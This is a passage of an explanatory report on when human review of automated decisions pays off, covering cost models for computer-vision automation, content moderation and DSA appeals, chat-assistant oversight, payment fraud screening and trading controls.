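C = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × wτY + κ

The term wτY is the cost of doing everything by hand, where w is the wage, τ is the time per decision and Y is the number of decisions. The AI could in principle replace a share δ of that time. The cost of the AI, κ, rises with both its accuracy and the number of decisions.

Suppose the clerks spend 80% of their time grading and the rest folding and shelving, which the AI can't do. Over five years, an AI that narrows each item to two grades costs $4 million, and one that grades as well as the clerks without their help costs $7 million. The table gives the total cost for three sizes of retailer.

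| Labour cost without AI | No automation | Partial automation | Full automation of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $4 million | $5.4 million | $7.8 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $7.6 million | $9 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $40 million | $27 million |

The small retailer should buy no AI, the medium one should automate partially, and the large one should automate all the grading. Partial automation is cheapest when labour costs are between $6.25 million and $18.75 million.

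To estimate how steeply the cost of accuracy rises, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model, training it further for a specific task, with 80 combinations of model size, number of training pictures and number of categories. They estimate that in a choice between two categories, a small system removes 80.4% of the uncertainty, while a system with four times as many pictures and 100 times the training computation removes 91.1%. At their default price of $6.19 per picture, which covers five years of renewing the data, the extra 75,000 pictures alone cost about $464,000. With 500 categories, the same upgrade raises the share of uncertainty removed from 35.1% to 75.1%, so extra accuracy is better value when the task is hard and the system is still poor.

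### One firm or the whole economy

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in American jobs, such as checking X-rays of luggage. In 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people who said they knew the jobs, and asked how often workers make mistakes. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many visual judgements each task involves and how many categories each judgement has, and five researchers checked the estimates. They took wages and firm sizes from official statistics.

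The results are shares of the pay for work that computer vision could technically do:

| Who uses one system | Full automation pays | Partial automation pays | No automation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

If each firm builds its own system, about 11% of this visual work is worth automating. That 11% is at a few very large employers, and over 99.99% of firms automate nothing. Even if all firms share one system, the work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

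Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* reports that Martin Fleming, a co-author, told a 2026 conference that it is "pervasive across all of these tasks". Li and colleagues' figures support this for firms that build their own systems, but not for widely shared systems, where full automation covers nearly all the work. When firms in the same industry share a system and automate only partially, the AI still does 93.4% of the visual work on average.

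The single-firm result depends heavily on a fixed cost of $3.49 million over five years, mostly the pay of engineers and other specialists. Li and colleagues took this figure from one IBM forecasting project and adjusted it for inflation. Automation can therefore save a firm money only if the firm already spends at least about $700,000 a year on the visual part of one task, and few firms do.

### Why scale favours automation

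A fixed cost is the same whether the system makes a thousand decisions or a billion. If F is the fixed cost, N the number of decisions and v the computing cost of each one, the average cost of a machine decision is

F / N + v

The first part shrinks as N grows. The cost of human review per check hardly falls, because ten times as many checks take nearly ten times as many hours.

If a machine with a fixed cost of $3.49 million replaces a check that costs $0.15, and v is negligible, the machine pays for itself after about 23 million decisions. TikTok receives that many videos in about 72 minutes. A platform's system would cost far more than IBM's project, but even at 1,000 times the price it would break even in 50 days.

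The turbine plant described at the start of the report makes 300 blades a day, or 375,000 in five years of 250 working days. A system built for that plant alone would cost $9.30 a blade, more than the $7.50 the plant pays for an inspector's time. If 20 such plants shared the system, it would cost each of them about $0.47 a blade. A supplier can give a small factory some of a platform's advantage of scale, provided the factories' parts and cameras are similar enough. Li and colleagues treat a single system for the whole economy as an upper bound. The need for similarity also limits sharing within a platform, since a system that works well in English may need new data and testing for a language with few users.

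Scale doesn't change the break-even rule for a human check, because the check's saving and cost both apply to a single decision. But a large service has more reason to pay for accuracy, and greater accuracy weakens the case for checking ordinary decisions. Suppose a $1 million upgrade cuts a platform's error rate from 2% to 1%, and each error costs $0.50. The upgrade saves half a cent per decision and pays for itself after 200 million decisions, which takes about ten hours at TikTok's volume but five and a half years on a forum with 100,000 posts a day. After the upgrade, a human check that catches 80% of errors saves 0.4 cents per post instead of 0.8, so human review is even less worthwhile than before.

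### What the model leaves out

Li and colleagues treat people and AI as perfect substitutes, so they assume that when the AI narrows eight grades to two, the clerk only has to choose between those two. But the clerk has to notice when neither is right, and the mammogram readers described earlier often missed cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The time saved is also uncertain, since seeing the AI's estimate saved people very little time in the earlier fact-checking experiment.

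The model also assumes a fixed number of decisions. With partial automation, the retailer's clerks do 36% of their former work on each item. If cheaper grading led the retailer to accept three times as many returns, the clerks would have 8% more work in total than before automation. Whether automation reduces people's work depends on how much demand grows when the cost falls.

Gains from exceeding human accuracy are also missing. For the machined part, where an error costs $400, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is worth $4 a part even if it saves no labour. Li and colleagues reply that a system as accurate as a worker will nearly always become affordable before a better one does, because cost rises so steeply with accuracy. That is reasonable for a firm that trains its own system step by step, but less convincing for one that rents a general model, which may already be more accurate than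 the firm's staff.

### When general models make accuracy cheap

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of three to 18. A given level of accuracy therefore becomes much cheaper within a year, but the best available accuracy is still expensive. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested AI agents on 690 workplace tasks and found that Qwen3.5 outperformed GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost, though even the strongest model failed one task in 40.

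Cheaper computing would barely reduce the $3.49 million fixed cost in Li and colleagues' model, because most of it is wages. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed to recognise images at a fixed accuracy halves every nine months, but engineers' wages don't fall with it. A firm that rents a ready-made model can avoid much of the engineering. If renting cut both AI prices in the retailer example by 90%, to $0.4 million and $0.7 million, the small retailer would go from no automation to full automation, at a total cost of $1.5 million. The 11% figure assumes that each firm develops its own system, so it is probably too low for firms that can rent one.

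As AI models get cheaper, human checks become most of the cost. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), an inexpensive Google model completed tasks with 78% accuracy at an average of $0.03 each. If a person checked each result for $0.50, the checks would make up 94% of the total cost. A further tenfold fall in the model's price would reduce that total by only 5%. Skipping the checks would save far more, but would leave more than a fifth of the results wrong.

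### Firms that automate what they can't afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes this imbalance its main subject. In the simplified version of its model, the two costs are

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is the difficulty of the task, K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge, w is the wage, t is the time before an error becomes apparent, and S is the checker's experience. A firm automates when automating costs less than the wage, and verifies when verifying costs less than its budget for checking.

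Suppose an AI writes software changes whose faults take two hours to appear. The wage is $60, the checker's experience is 2, and the firm will spend up to $40 on verification. Automation costs $100, so people do the work. If K doubles, automation costs $50 and the firm switches to AI. Verification still costs $60, which is over the $40 limit, so nobody checks the changes. This case falls in what the paper calls the Runaway Risk Zone, where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

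A firm that ignores harm to outsiders, like the lender that wrongly refused the electrician, sets its budget for checking too low. The paper's remedies either lower the cost of verification or raise the budget for it. Monitoring that reveals faults in one hour would halve the cost from $60 to $30. Making firms liable for the harm could raise their budgets above $60. Training would raise experience (S), which otherwise falls as AI takes over the routine work that people learn from. If S halved, verification would cost $120.

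The prediction is basically sound, but the verification formula can greatly overstate the cost. A bad loan may take three years to default, yet an officer can read the file in 20 minutes. The paper multiplies the wage by the whole delay because someone bears the risk until the outcome is known, but bearing that risk doesn't take three years of labour. The model also treats each kind of task as either affordable to verify or not, which leaves out audit sampling. The firm can't afford $60 to check every software change, but checking one in 20 would cost only $3 per change on average and would reveal a rise in the error rate. Where errors do little harm, as with most social media posts, leaving the work unchecked may be the right choice for society as well as for the firm.

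### Workers who check too little

A firm may not get the checks it pays for, because the worker decides how carefully to look. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. The worker and the employer both gain from success and lose from failure, but the employer has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

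With the default numbers, the worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose the worker loses 1.3 points to the effort of doing the task by hand, and the employer counts 30% of that loss. Suppose also that the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worth the effort. Doing the task by hand is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.3 = 3.2 points to the worker. Handing it to the AI is worth 3.1, so the worker does it by hand.

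If the AI's success rate then rises from 65% to 66%, handing over the task is worth 3.24 points to the worker, who switches to the AI. The success rate on the task falls from 75% to 66%. The worker gains 0.04 points, while the employer's benefit falls from 7.11 points to 5.16. The improvement in the AI makes the results worse even though the worker is unbiased and knows the AI's exact success rate.

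Huang and colleagues prove that such sudden switches are a general feature of their model. Workers do the task by hand, give it to AI without checking the output, or give it to AI and verify the output. A small change in ability can move them from one option to another. Adding a cost that rises with reliance on AI makes the switch more gradual. Workers who are good at finding AI errors tend to verify, and AI improves their results.

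Employers can change the outcome by rewarding success, or by rewarding checking where they can observe it. In the example, a bonus of half a point per success would be just enough to make the worker return to doing the task by hand. The bonus would cost the employer 0.375 points on average and recover 1.95. Huang and colleagues find that the same bonus can affect workers differently, so an employer would need to know how well each one checks.

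Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help. The AI alone matched them in 14. With AI help, the clinician's average time per case fell from 172.5 seconds to 116.8. From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

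### Where the three models agree and differ

In all three models, people keep some of the work only while their time is worth its cost to the decision-maker. The models differ in who the decision-maker is and which losses they count.

| Model | Who decides | What limits automation | What better or cheaper AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The firm | The cost of matching workers' accuracy | Reduce human work at the same accuracy |
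| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | The firm, which may ignore harm to outsiders | The cost of doing the work by machine | Increase the share of work nobody checks |
| Huang and colleagues | The worker, who bears part of the employer's loss | The worker's own gain from doing the task by hand | Lower accuracy when the worker stops doing or checking the task |

Li and colleagues find no loss of quality because they require the finished work to be as accurate as before. The other two models don't have that requirement, so quality can fall even though everyone acts rationally. The remedies for the two models differ. Making the firm liable for harm to outsiders gives it a reason to pay for checks, but the worker may still skip them. Rewarding the worker for careful checking addresses that problem, but not harm the firm has no reason to prevent.

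The models also differ on whether human checking of AI can last. In Li and colleagues' model, it lasts as long as the final gains in accuracy cost more than the labour they would save. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that it will decay unless firms invest in training, because checkers lose the practice that made them good at it. In Huang and colleagues' model, it can last among workers who verify well, even while others with the same AI stop checking.

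An organisation can tell these cases apart by auditing a random sample of finished work and recording how long people spend on the work. If human time falls and accuracy doesn't, the result fits Li and colleagues' model. If both fall, the organisation should find out whether it stopped paying for checks or its staff stopped doing them.

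## Online platforms: content moderation and chat assistants

A large platform can spread the cost of automated moderation over hundreds of millions of posts a day, so software makes most of the first decisions. People handle complaints and some of the cases that software can't settle, and they review samples to measure how well the system works.

### How a post passes through moderation

When someone uploads a video, software first compares it with known material, so a single human decision can cover every later copy. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) describes two such checks at YouTube. One uses hashes, or digital fingerprints, to find and remove new copies of known child abuse videos. The other, Content ID, looks for copyrighted material and applies whatever the copyright owner chose beforehand, such as blocking the video or taking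 a share of its revenue.

Platforms have to score new material instead. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes its moderation labels, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.6 million of them from 2025. Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier, which scores each one from 0 to 1 in about a hundred visual categories. Fixed rules then turn some of the scores into labels. In the rules Bluesky published in 2024, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces a self-harm label. Depending on the label, users' apps hide the post, cover it with a warning or just display the label. YouTube's software can also restrict a video to adults, limit its advertising income or send it to a person.

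Human moderators take far longer to label posts than software does. The median delay between a Bluesky post and its label was 5.5 seconds for pornography, 10.8 days for threats and 13 days for intolerance. Singh and colleagues infer from the delays that people apply the slow labels, and Bluesky's transparency report confirms this for threats and intolerance. Most of the people who will ever see a threat have probably seen it by the time a moderator labels it. TikTok is faster overall. It removed 92.7% of violating videos within 24 hours of posting in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica, but nearly 14 million stayed up longer.

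To measure accuracy, Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones themselves. They agreed that the post was harmful for 90.3% of the automated labels and 75.5% of the labels that rely more on people. The second figure may be too low, because many of those posts were replies and the researchers couldn't see the conversation. Among the random posts they found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled six of the ten that its software is supposed to find and none of the 17 that need human judgement. With so few harmful posts in the sample, the true share of harmful posts that Bluesky labels could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

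Faster moderators wouldn't fix most of these misses, because moderators mainly see posts that users report or software flags. To find the cause, Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled images similar to ones Bluesky had labelled, and identified 36 harmful posts that the system had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score was just too low to trigger a rule. The other 14 had high scores in categories that no rule used. Lower thresholds would catch some of the 22 but cause more false alarms, and they wouldn't catch any of the 14.

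### Checking every restriction and checking every post

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons. A public database collects these statements (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed all 630.27 million statements that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube filed in the second half of 2025.

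That is about 3.4 million statements a day. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each restriction, the work would take about 28,500 hours a day. That would require about 3,600 people on eight-hour shifts each day, or 5,000 staff working five days a week, before allowing for holidays and idle time. At $18 an hour, wages would total roughly $190 million a year across the eight platforms.

The platforms already employ moderators on this scale. TikTok reported 3,738 for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, and Google reported over 8,600 full-time equivalents for YouTube worldwide in June 2025. TikTok's share of the checks would need about 1,340 staff, more than a third of its EU moderators. TikTok would have to hire, because its current moderators already have work to do, but the expense is conceivable. The value of the checks depends on how much harm a wrongful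 restriction does. If 5% of restrictions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, a $0.15 check is worthwhile when the average mistake does at least $3.75 worth of harm.

The table gives the estimated cost of checking every post, based on the same 30 seconds, the same wage and TikTok's worldwide figures for April to June 2026.

| What people check | Videos a day | Hours a day | Staff | Wages a year |
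|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed videos | 2.1 million | 17,200 | 3,000 | $113 million |
| All new videos | 464 million | 3.9 million | 677,000 | $25 billion |

Even platforms with fewer, longer uploads would need far more staff to review everything than a short check per video implies. YouTube receives over 20 million videos a day, so spending 30 seconds on each would take about 29,000 staff, a little over three times its present moderation workforce. But 30 seconds covers little of a half-hour video, and an average of five minutes each would take about 290,000 staff.

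YouTube uses audit sampling to estimate how much its system misses, with reviewers judging the videos in a random sample of views. A video's chance of being sampled is proportional to its views, so the estimate reflects what people actually watch. In the second quarter of 2025, 0.14% to 0.15% of views were of videos that broke the rules, excluding spam. If the same rate applied to YouTube's short videos, which now get over 200 billion views a day, about 280 million of those daily views would be of violating videos.

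### Conflicting records of automation

Each statement of reasons also records how far the detection and the decision were automated. TikTok marks about 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram mark none that way, and X describes nearly all of its decisions as manual. Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the same platforms' six-monthly transparency reports. The counts in the table cover restrictions that a platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms.

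| Platform | Automation recorded in the database | Restrictions in the database | Restrictions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Facebook | None fully automated | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | None fully automated | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
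| X | Almost none | None | 20.9 million |

X filed only about 220,000 statements, all concerning illegal content. Nearly all describe a decision made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes a mix of machine learning and human review, in which software flags content for moderators. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but mark no individual decision as fully automated. Pinterest's transparency report also shows very high levels of full automation. YouTube's main discrepancy is in volume. Excluding adverts, it reported 30 million restrictions of this kind but filed statements for only 170,000.

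Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data which record is right. Platforms may make mistakes, count different things or interpret the categories differently. If software proposes a removal and a moderator confirms it in two seconds, one company might call the decision manual and another partly automated. Trujillo and colleagues therefore ask the Commission for more exact definitions. Until it provides them, the database doesn't reliably show how much human review any platform carries out. The staffing estimate depends less on which record is right. If the transparency reports are right, the eight platforms imposed about 794 million restrictions on their own initiative, and checking them all would take 6,300 staff instead of 5,000.

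The accuracy figures that platforms report are no easier to interpret. TikTok reports a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, meaning that 2.4% of the content it flagged was acceptable. If the same error rate applied to TikTok's fully automated statements, about 3.7 million restrictions would be wrong in six months, or 20,000 a day. YouTube reports that its software finds 99.96% of violating adverts but only 0.15% of violating user content. But Google reports that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content on YouTube, so the 0.15% is either a mistake or a measure of something else.

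### Appeals

Appeals let platforms review decisions after making them. About 30% of 165 million appealed decisions were reversed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents this as evidence that users can now exercise their rights, but it is weak evidence about how often platforms are wrong.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 20,000 of the removals (2%) are mistakes. If 30% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, the platform gets 6,000 appeals. If one in 70 of the other users also appeals, it gets another 14,000. Careful reviewers would reverse 6,000 of the 20,000 appealed removals, or 30%, although only 2% of all removals were wrong.

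Reversals do set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out. The three work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. If R is the number of removals a platform reverses on appeal, and ε is the share of reversals that don't really concede a mistake, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R

A platform might reverse a removal that wasn't a mistake, either out of goodwill or because the user supplied new evidence. In the paper's illustration, a platform aims to be wrong in no more than 3% of removals. It removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 of them. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were not real corrections. This holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because mistakes among the unappealed removals could only raise the total. Since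 reversals don't count those mistakes, a low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform is accurate. The paper doesn't test this argument on any platform's records.

The 30% average also combines different kinds of decisions. In the first half of 2025, Google reversed 72% of the decisions that users challenged on Google Shopping, 51% on YouTube, and 7% in a category that includes terminated Google accounts. Most of the YouTube reversals lifted limits on advertising income, which Google describes as an expected outcome. Software restricts the income quickly, the video's creator objects, and Google usually decides within a day. A high reversal rate is tolerable for these limits because the mistakes are brief and the platform can undo most of the harm.

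Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which platforms can't make solely by automated means. Software may still sort the complaints, gather the evidence and suggest an answer. The rule doesn't require a person to check removals that nobody complains about. If the 165 million appeals arrived evenly over two years, there were about 226,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take 18,800 hours a day, or about 3,300 staff. That is less labour than a 30-second check of every restriction on the eight platforms, and it gives each disputed case ten times as long.

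The wording allows much less. A supervisor who reads only a few of the thousands of suggested answers they oversee might satisfy it, and someone who confirms each suggestion in two seconds has a stronger claim to compliance. Users also have to be able to find and use the complaint system. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports a preliminary finding that the means Meta gives users to challenge moderation decisions don't comply with the Act.

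A user who loses an appeal to the platform, or gets no answer, can go to an independent body. The *Transparency Report* of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers more than 10,200 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. In the nearly 3,000 cases where the body could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Most of those cases concerned content that a platform had left up. Because these users had chosen to pursue their disputes further, the 59% is even less representative than the 30%.

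In the other 72% of cases the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Its rulings aren't binding, and it isn't consistently told whether platforms carry them out. Decisions took 65 days on average, which is too late to help much if a platform wrongly removes a post about next week's election.

### The case for more moderators

People can often use context that software misses. Google acknowledges that algorithms can't always tell terrorist propaganda from human rights footage, or hate speech from provocative comedy. In a random sample from Bluesky, the automated system missed all 17 harmful posts that needed human judgement. Meanwhile, TikTok has cut its EU moderators by 41% from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

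The shortage is worst in smaller languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Larger platforms also have few moderators for some languages. In June 2025, YouTube had 250 moderators who had recently reviewed at least ten videos in French, but only six who had done so in Slovak, three in Irish and none in Maltese. Six people are barely enough to keep one Slovak reviewer on duty day and night. Other moderators can use translation tools, and can judge some images without knowing the language, but a sarcastic remark in Slovak may have to wait for a Slovak speaker.

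Defenders of automation reply that hiring more reviewers wouldn't restore human review of every post, and that waiting for human review lets harm spread. They add that the work can harm moderators, because checking removals all day exposes them to violence and abuse that most users never see. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress and other conditions. Singh and colleagues list moderators' lower exposure to such material as one benefit of automation. For example, when a video's hash matches that of a known abuse video, nobody has to watch it again.

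Employers can reduce the harm, though this adds to the review cost. Google offers reviewers counselling during such work and for a year after they leave it, and gives guidance on how long to spend on sensitive material each day. Its review tools can show images in black and white, which its researchers found made violent content less distressing. If a platform limited reviewers to four hours of such material in an eight-hour day and had no other work for them, the wages for each 30-second check would double from $0.15 to $0.30.

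The harm to moderators is a good reason not to have people recheck millions of obvious removals, but a much weaker reason not to hire Slovak speakers, answer reports of threats sooner or read appeals properly. Software is least reliable in those cases, and many of them involve arguments and insults rather than graphic images. Platforms also need to select posts for review better, because new moderators can't act on threats that users don't report and software doesn't flag.

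### Chat assistants

The case against checking every item is stronger for chat assistants. A video's creator loses little by waiting a minute for approval, but someone talking to an assistant expects a reply within seconds and often needs it before asking the next question. In a conversation with ten replies, a 30-second check of each would add five minutes even if a reviewer were always free.

The volume is also larger. Users sent OpenAI's ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or 2.6 billion a day, according to OpenAI and academic researchers. If each message got one reply and each reply took 30 seconds to check, checking them all would require about 3.7 million staff. A reviewer might also need to read the whole conversation to judge one reply, which would take longer.

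Human review of chats intrudes on users' privacy, however many reviewers a platform hires. People ask assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages, while the author of a public post wants strangers to read it. Privacy also weakens after-the-fact review. Anyone who sees a threat on a social network can report it, but only the user sees a chat, and they may not recognise a wrong answer or may have wanted the harmful one.

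Companies therefore rely mostly on controls that act before or during the conversation. They train the model to refuse some requests and answer others carefully, and they test it before release. Developers can retrain an assistant, unlike a platform's users, so correcting one fault can improve millions of later answers. During the conversation, other software can score the user's message and the reply, and block either one. Staff may later read a sample of conversations, or those that users complain about, to look for faults the tests missed.

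People still review some conversations individually. In August 2025 OpenAI described a small team that reads conversations in which its software detects a plan to harm someone else. The team can ban the user and refer an imminent threat to the police. This selective review usually happens after the assistant has replied, so the reply has to be safe without it.

Selecting messages for human review is difficult because serious cases are rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 2.6 billion messages a day, that is about 1.3 million. If software could identify them perfectly, about 1,900 staff could spend 30 seconds on each. Software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would produce about 26 million false alarms a day, or about 22 for every real case it caught. Reviewing everything it flagged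 would take 39,000 staff. An automatic reply that offers a crisis line is far cheaper, arrives in time and does little harm when the alarm is false. A company can then reserve its human reviewers for the conversations with the highest scores.

Reviewing every reply is practical when an assistant handles fewer messages and has more time to answer them. If a shop's assistant drafts 200 emails to customers a day and the shop promises an answer by the next morning, a clerk who spends a minute on each draft can check them all in three hours and 20 minutes.

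## Payments, trading and driverless cars: decisions too fast for a person

A card payment, a stock order and a car approaching a pedestrian can all require a decision before a person could even press a button. People still set limits beforehand, deal with cases the software holds back, and correct mistakes later if the harm can still be reversed.

### Authorising a card payment

When a shopper clicks "purchase", the shop's website sends the card details and the amount to a payment processor, a company that connects shops to the banking system. The processor's software estimates the chance of fraud. If it accepts the payment, it sends a request over a card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer's software checks that the card is valid and the account has enough money or credit, applies its own fraud model, and approves or declines the request. The answer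 returns by the same route, usually within a few seconds. Approval reserves the money without moving it, and the shop collects it later, often when it ships the goods.

Stripe's *How we built it* describes Radar, the large payment processor's fraud check, as it worked around 2023. Radar examined more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and decided in under 100 milliseconds, less than half the time people took to press a button in the reaction test described earlier. It blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments.

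At that rate, Radar would block about 1,000 legitimate payments in every million. Only about one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent, so the same million would include about 1,000 frauds. Even if Radar caught every fraud, half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

Checking every payment by hand would be too expensive even if shoppers were willing to wait. Suppose a one-minute check costs $0.50, the reviewer catches 80% of frauds, and a missed fraud costs the full price of the order. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, checking saves more than it costs only for orders above $625.

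The cardholder is the one person who can often check a payment in time. Radar sends some risky payments for additional security checks, and a common one asks the cardholder to confirm the purchase in a banking app. Cardholders usually know at once whether a purchase is theirs, and the bank doesn't pay them to check. The method fails when a fraudster talks the cardholder into confirming, and some honest shoppers abandon the purchase at the extra step.

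### The hours before dispatch

A shop that sells physical goods has a second chance to review an order between payment and dispatch. A reviewer can look up the customer's earlier orders, compare the billing and delivery addresses, or phone the customer. If the order looks fraudulent, the shop cancels it and releases the reserved money. This period may last several hours, which leaves enough time for a five-minute check even if the order has to wait in a queue first.

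Many merchants use this window. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 people who manage online payments and fraud for merchants in 37 countries. On average, merchants screened 21% of orders manually, down from 25% in 2024, and declined 18% of the orders they screened manually. The share they screened digitally rose from 51% to 54%. The latest sample included more merchants from Europe and Latin America than earlier samples, which may explain part of the change.

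The averages appear to count each merchant equally, however many orders it handles. Members of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body made up mostly of large firms, screened 83% of orders digitally and significantly fewer by hand than other large firms. People may therefore review well under 21% of all online orders.

At a shop with 1,000 orders a day that matches the survey averages, staff would review 210 orders and decline about 38. At five minutes an order and $30 an hour, the work costs $525 a day, or about $14 per declined order. If only half of the declined orders were really fraudulent, the shop pays about $28 for each fraud it stops, and it also loses the profit on 19 good orders. That is probably worthwhile for a shop that sells $200 shoes, but not for one that sells $15 phone cases.

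Reviewers approve 82% of the orders they see, so a better rule for selecting orders could save much of this labour. Merchants have more reason to look for one now that 29% of them rank minimising operating costs as their top priority in fraud management, up from 10% in 2024, and 52% expect their spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall. Deng's framework assigns costs to approving, blocking and reviewing an order.

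Once the parcel has left, the remaining remedy is a refund. A cardholder who notices a fraudulent payment can dispute it, and the issuer can then take the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. The cardholder gets the money back, but the shop has usually lost both the goods and the payment. Disputes also take labour to resolve, and merchants in Visa's survey put the average cost at $82 per dispute when they believed the customer was misusing the process after a genuine purchase.

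### Digital goods and instant payments

A shop that sells game codes or gift cards has no shipping time in which to review an order. The customer expects the code within seconds, and a thief can resell it a minute later. The shop can delay large or unusual orders for review, but if it delays every order, it loses much of the appeal of a digital product. Some digital goods are safer because the seller can withdraw them. A streaming service can close an account opened with a stolen card, but a shop can't recover the value of a gift card once somebody has spent it.

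Instant payments leave the sender's bank no time to stop a transfer after approving it. They are bank transfers that reach the recipient within seconds, and EU law sets a limit of ten seconds at any hour of the day. A card approval only reserves the money, but an instant payment delivers it, and a fraudster can move it to another account at once. The sender usually has no equivalent of a chargeback. If the payment is for shoes, the shop can still examine the order before it ships them.

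In Visa's survey, 43% of merchants accepted real-time payments, and 38% had experienced fraud involving them in the past year, down from 45% a year earlier. Of the merchants that didn't accept them, 38% said they were highly likely to start within a year. As these payments spread, banks will have to make more decisions without the delay that cards allow.

A law can restore time for people to review suspicious payments. Since 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's order while staff contact the customer or the police. A false alarm can delay a legitimate payment, such as one for a house. British rules also require payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. Reimbursement moves the loss to the firms that can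 pay for more checks, as liability did for the lender and the electrician.

### Trading limits set in advance

Trading software can send or cancel an order in less than a millisecond. People therefore set limits on the software beforehand, and a separate automatic check compares each order with those limits before it reaches the exchange.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made such checks compulsory with its Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must block orders that would take it or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or have an obviously wrong price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

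Suppose a broker limits a trading program to $500,000 per order and $10 million of total exposure. If a typing error turns a $400,000 order into one for $4 million, the check on order size rejects it. A faulty program that sends the $400,000 order again and again would pass that check every time, but the exposure limit stops it after 25 orders. The broker needs both checks, and both run without a person.

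The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, also require a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Monitoring systems must alert staff within five seconds of a problem. A trading program must shut itself down after a preset number of repeated trades and stay off until a designated person restarts it, so a slow human response only prolongs the stop. If a trader wants to send an order that the automatic limits have blocked, risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, so people review this one kind of order case by case.

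A kill switch can't reverse completed trades. A firm that stops after buying $50 million of shares still owns them, and may lose money when it sells. Stopping can also add risk if the firm is halfway through a pair of trades meant to offset each other, because it is left with only one of them.

Exchanges also give people time to think by pausing the market. US exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is almost closing time. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. A trader can't judge a price move in a millisecond, but 15 minutes is long enough to find out whether a program has failed or the news justifies the fall.

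### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a trading firm, had people watching in 2012 when its software failed and nearly ruined it. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The eighth still contained an old function, and a reused setting switched it on. That function could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million, above the firm's early figure of $440 million.

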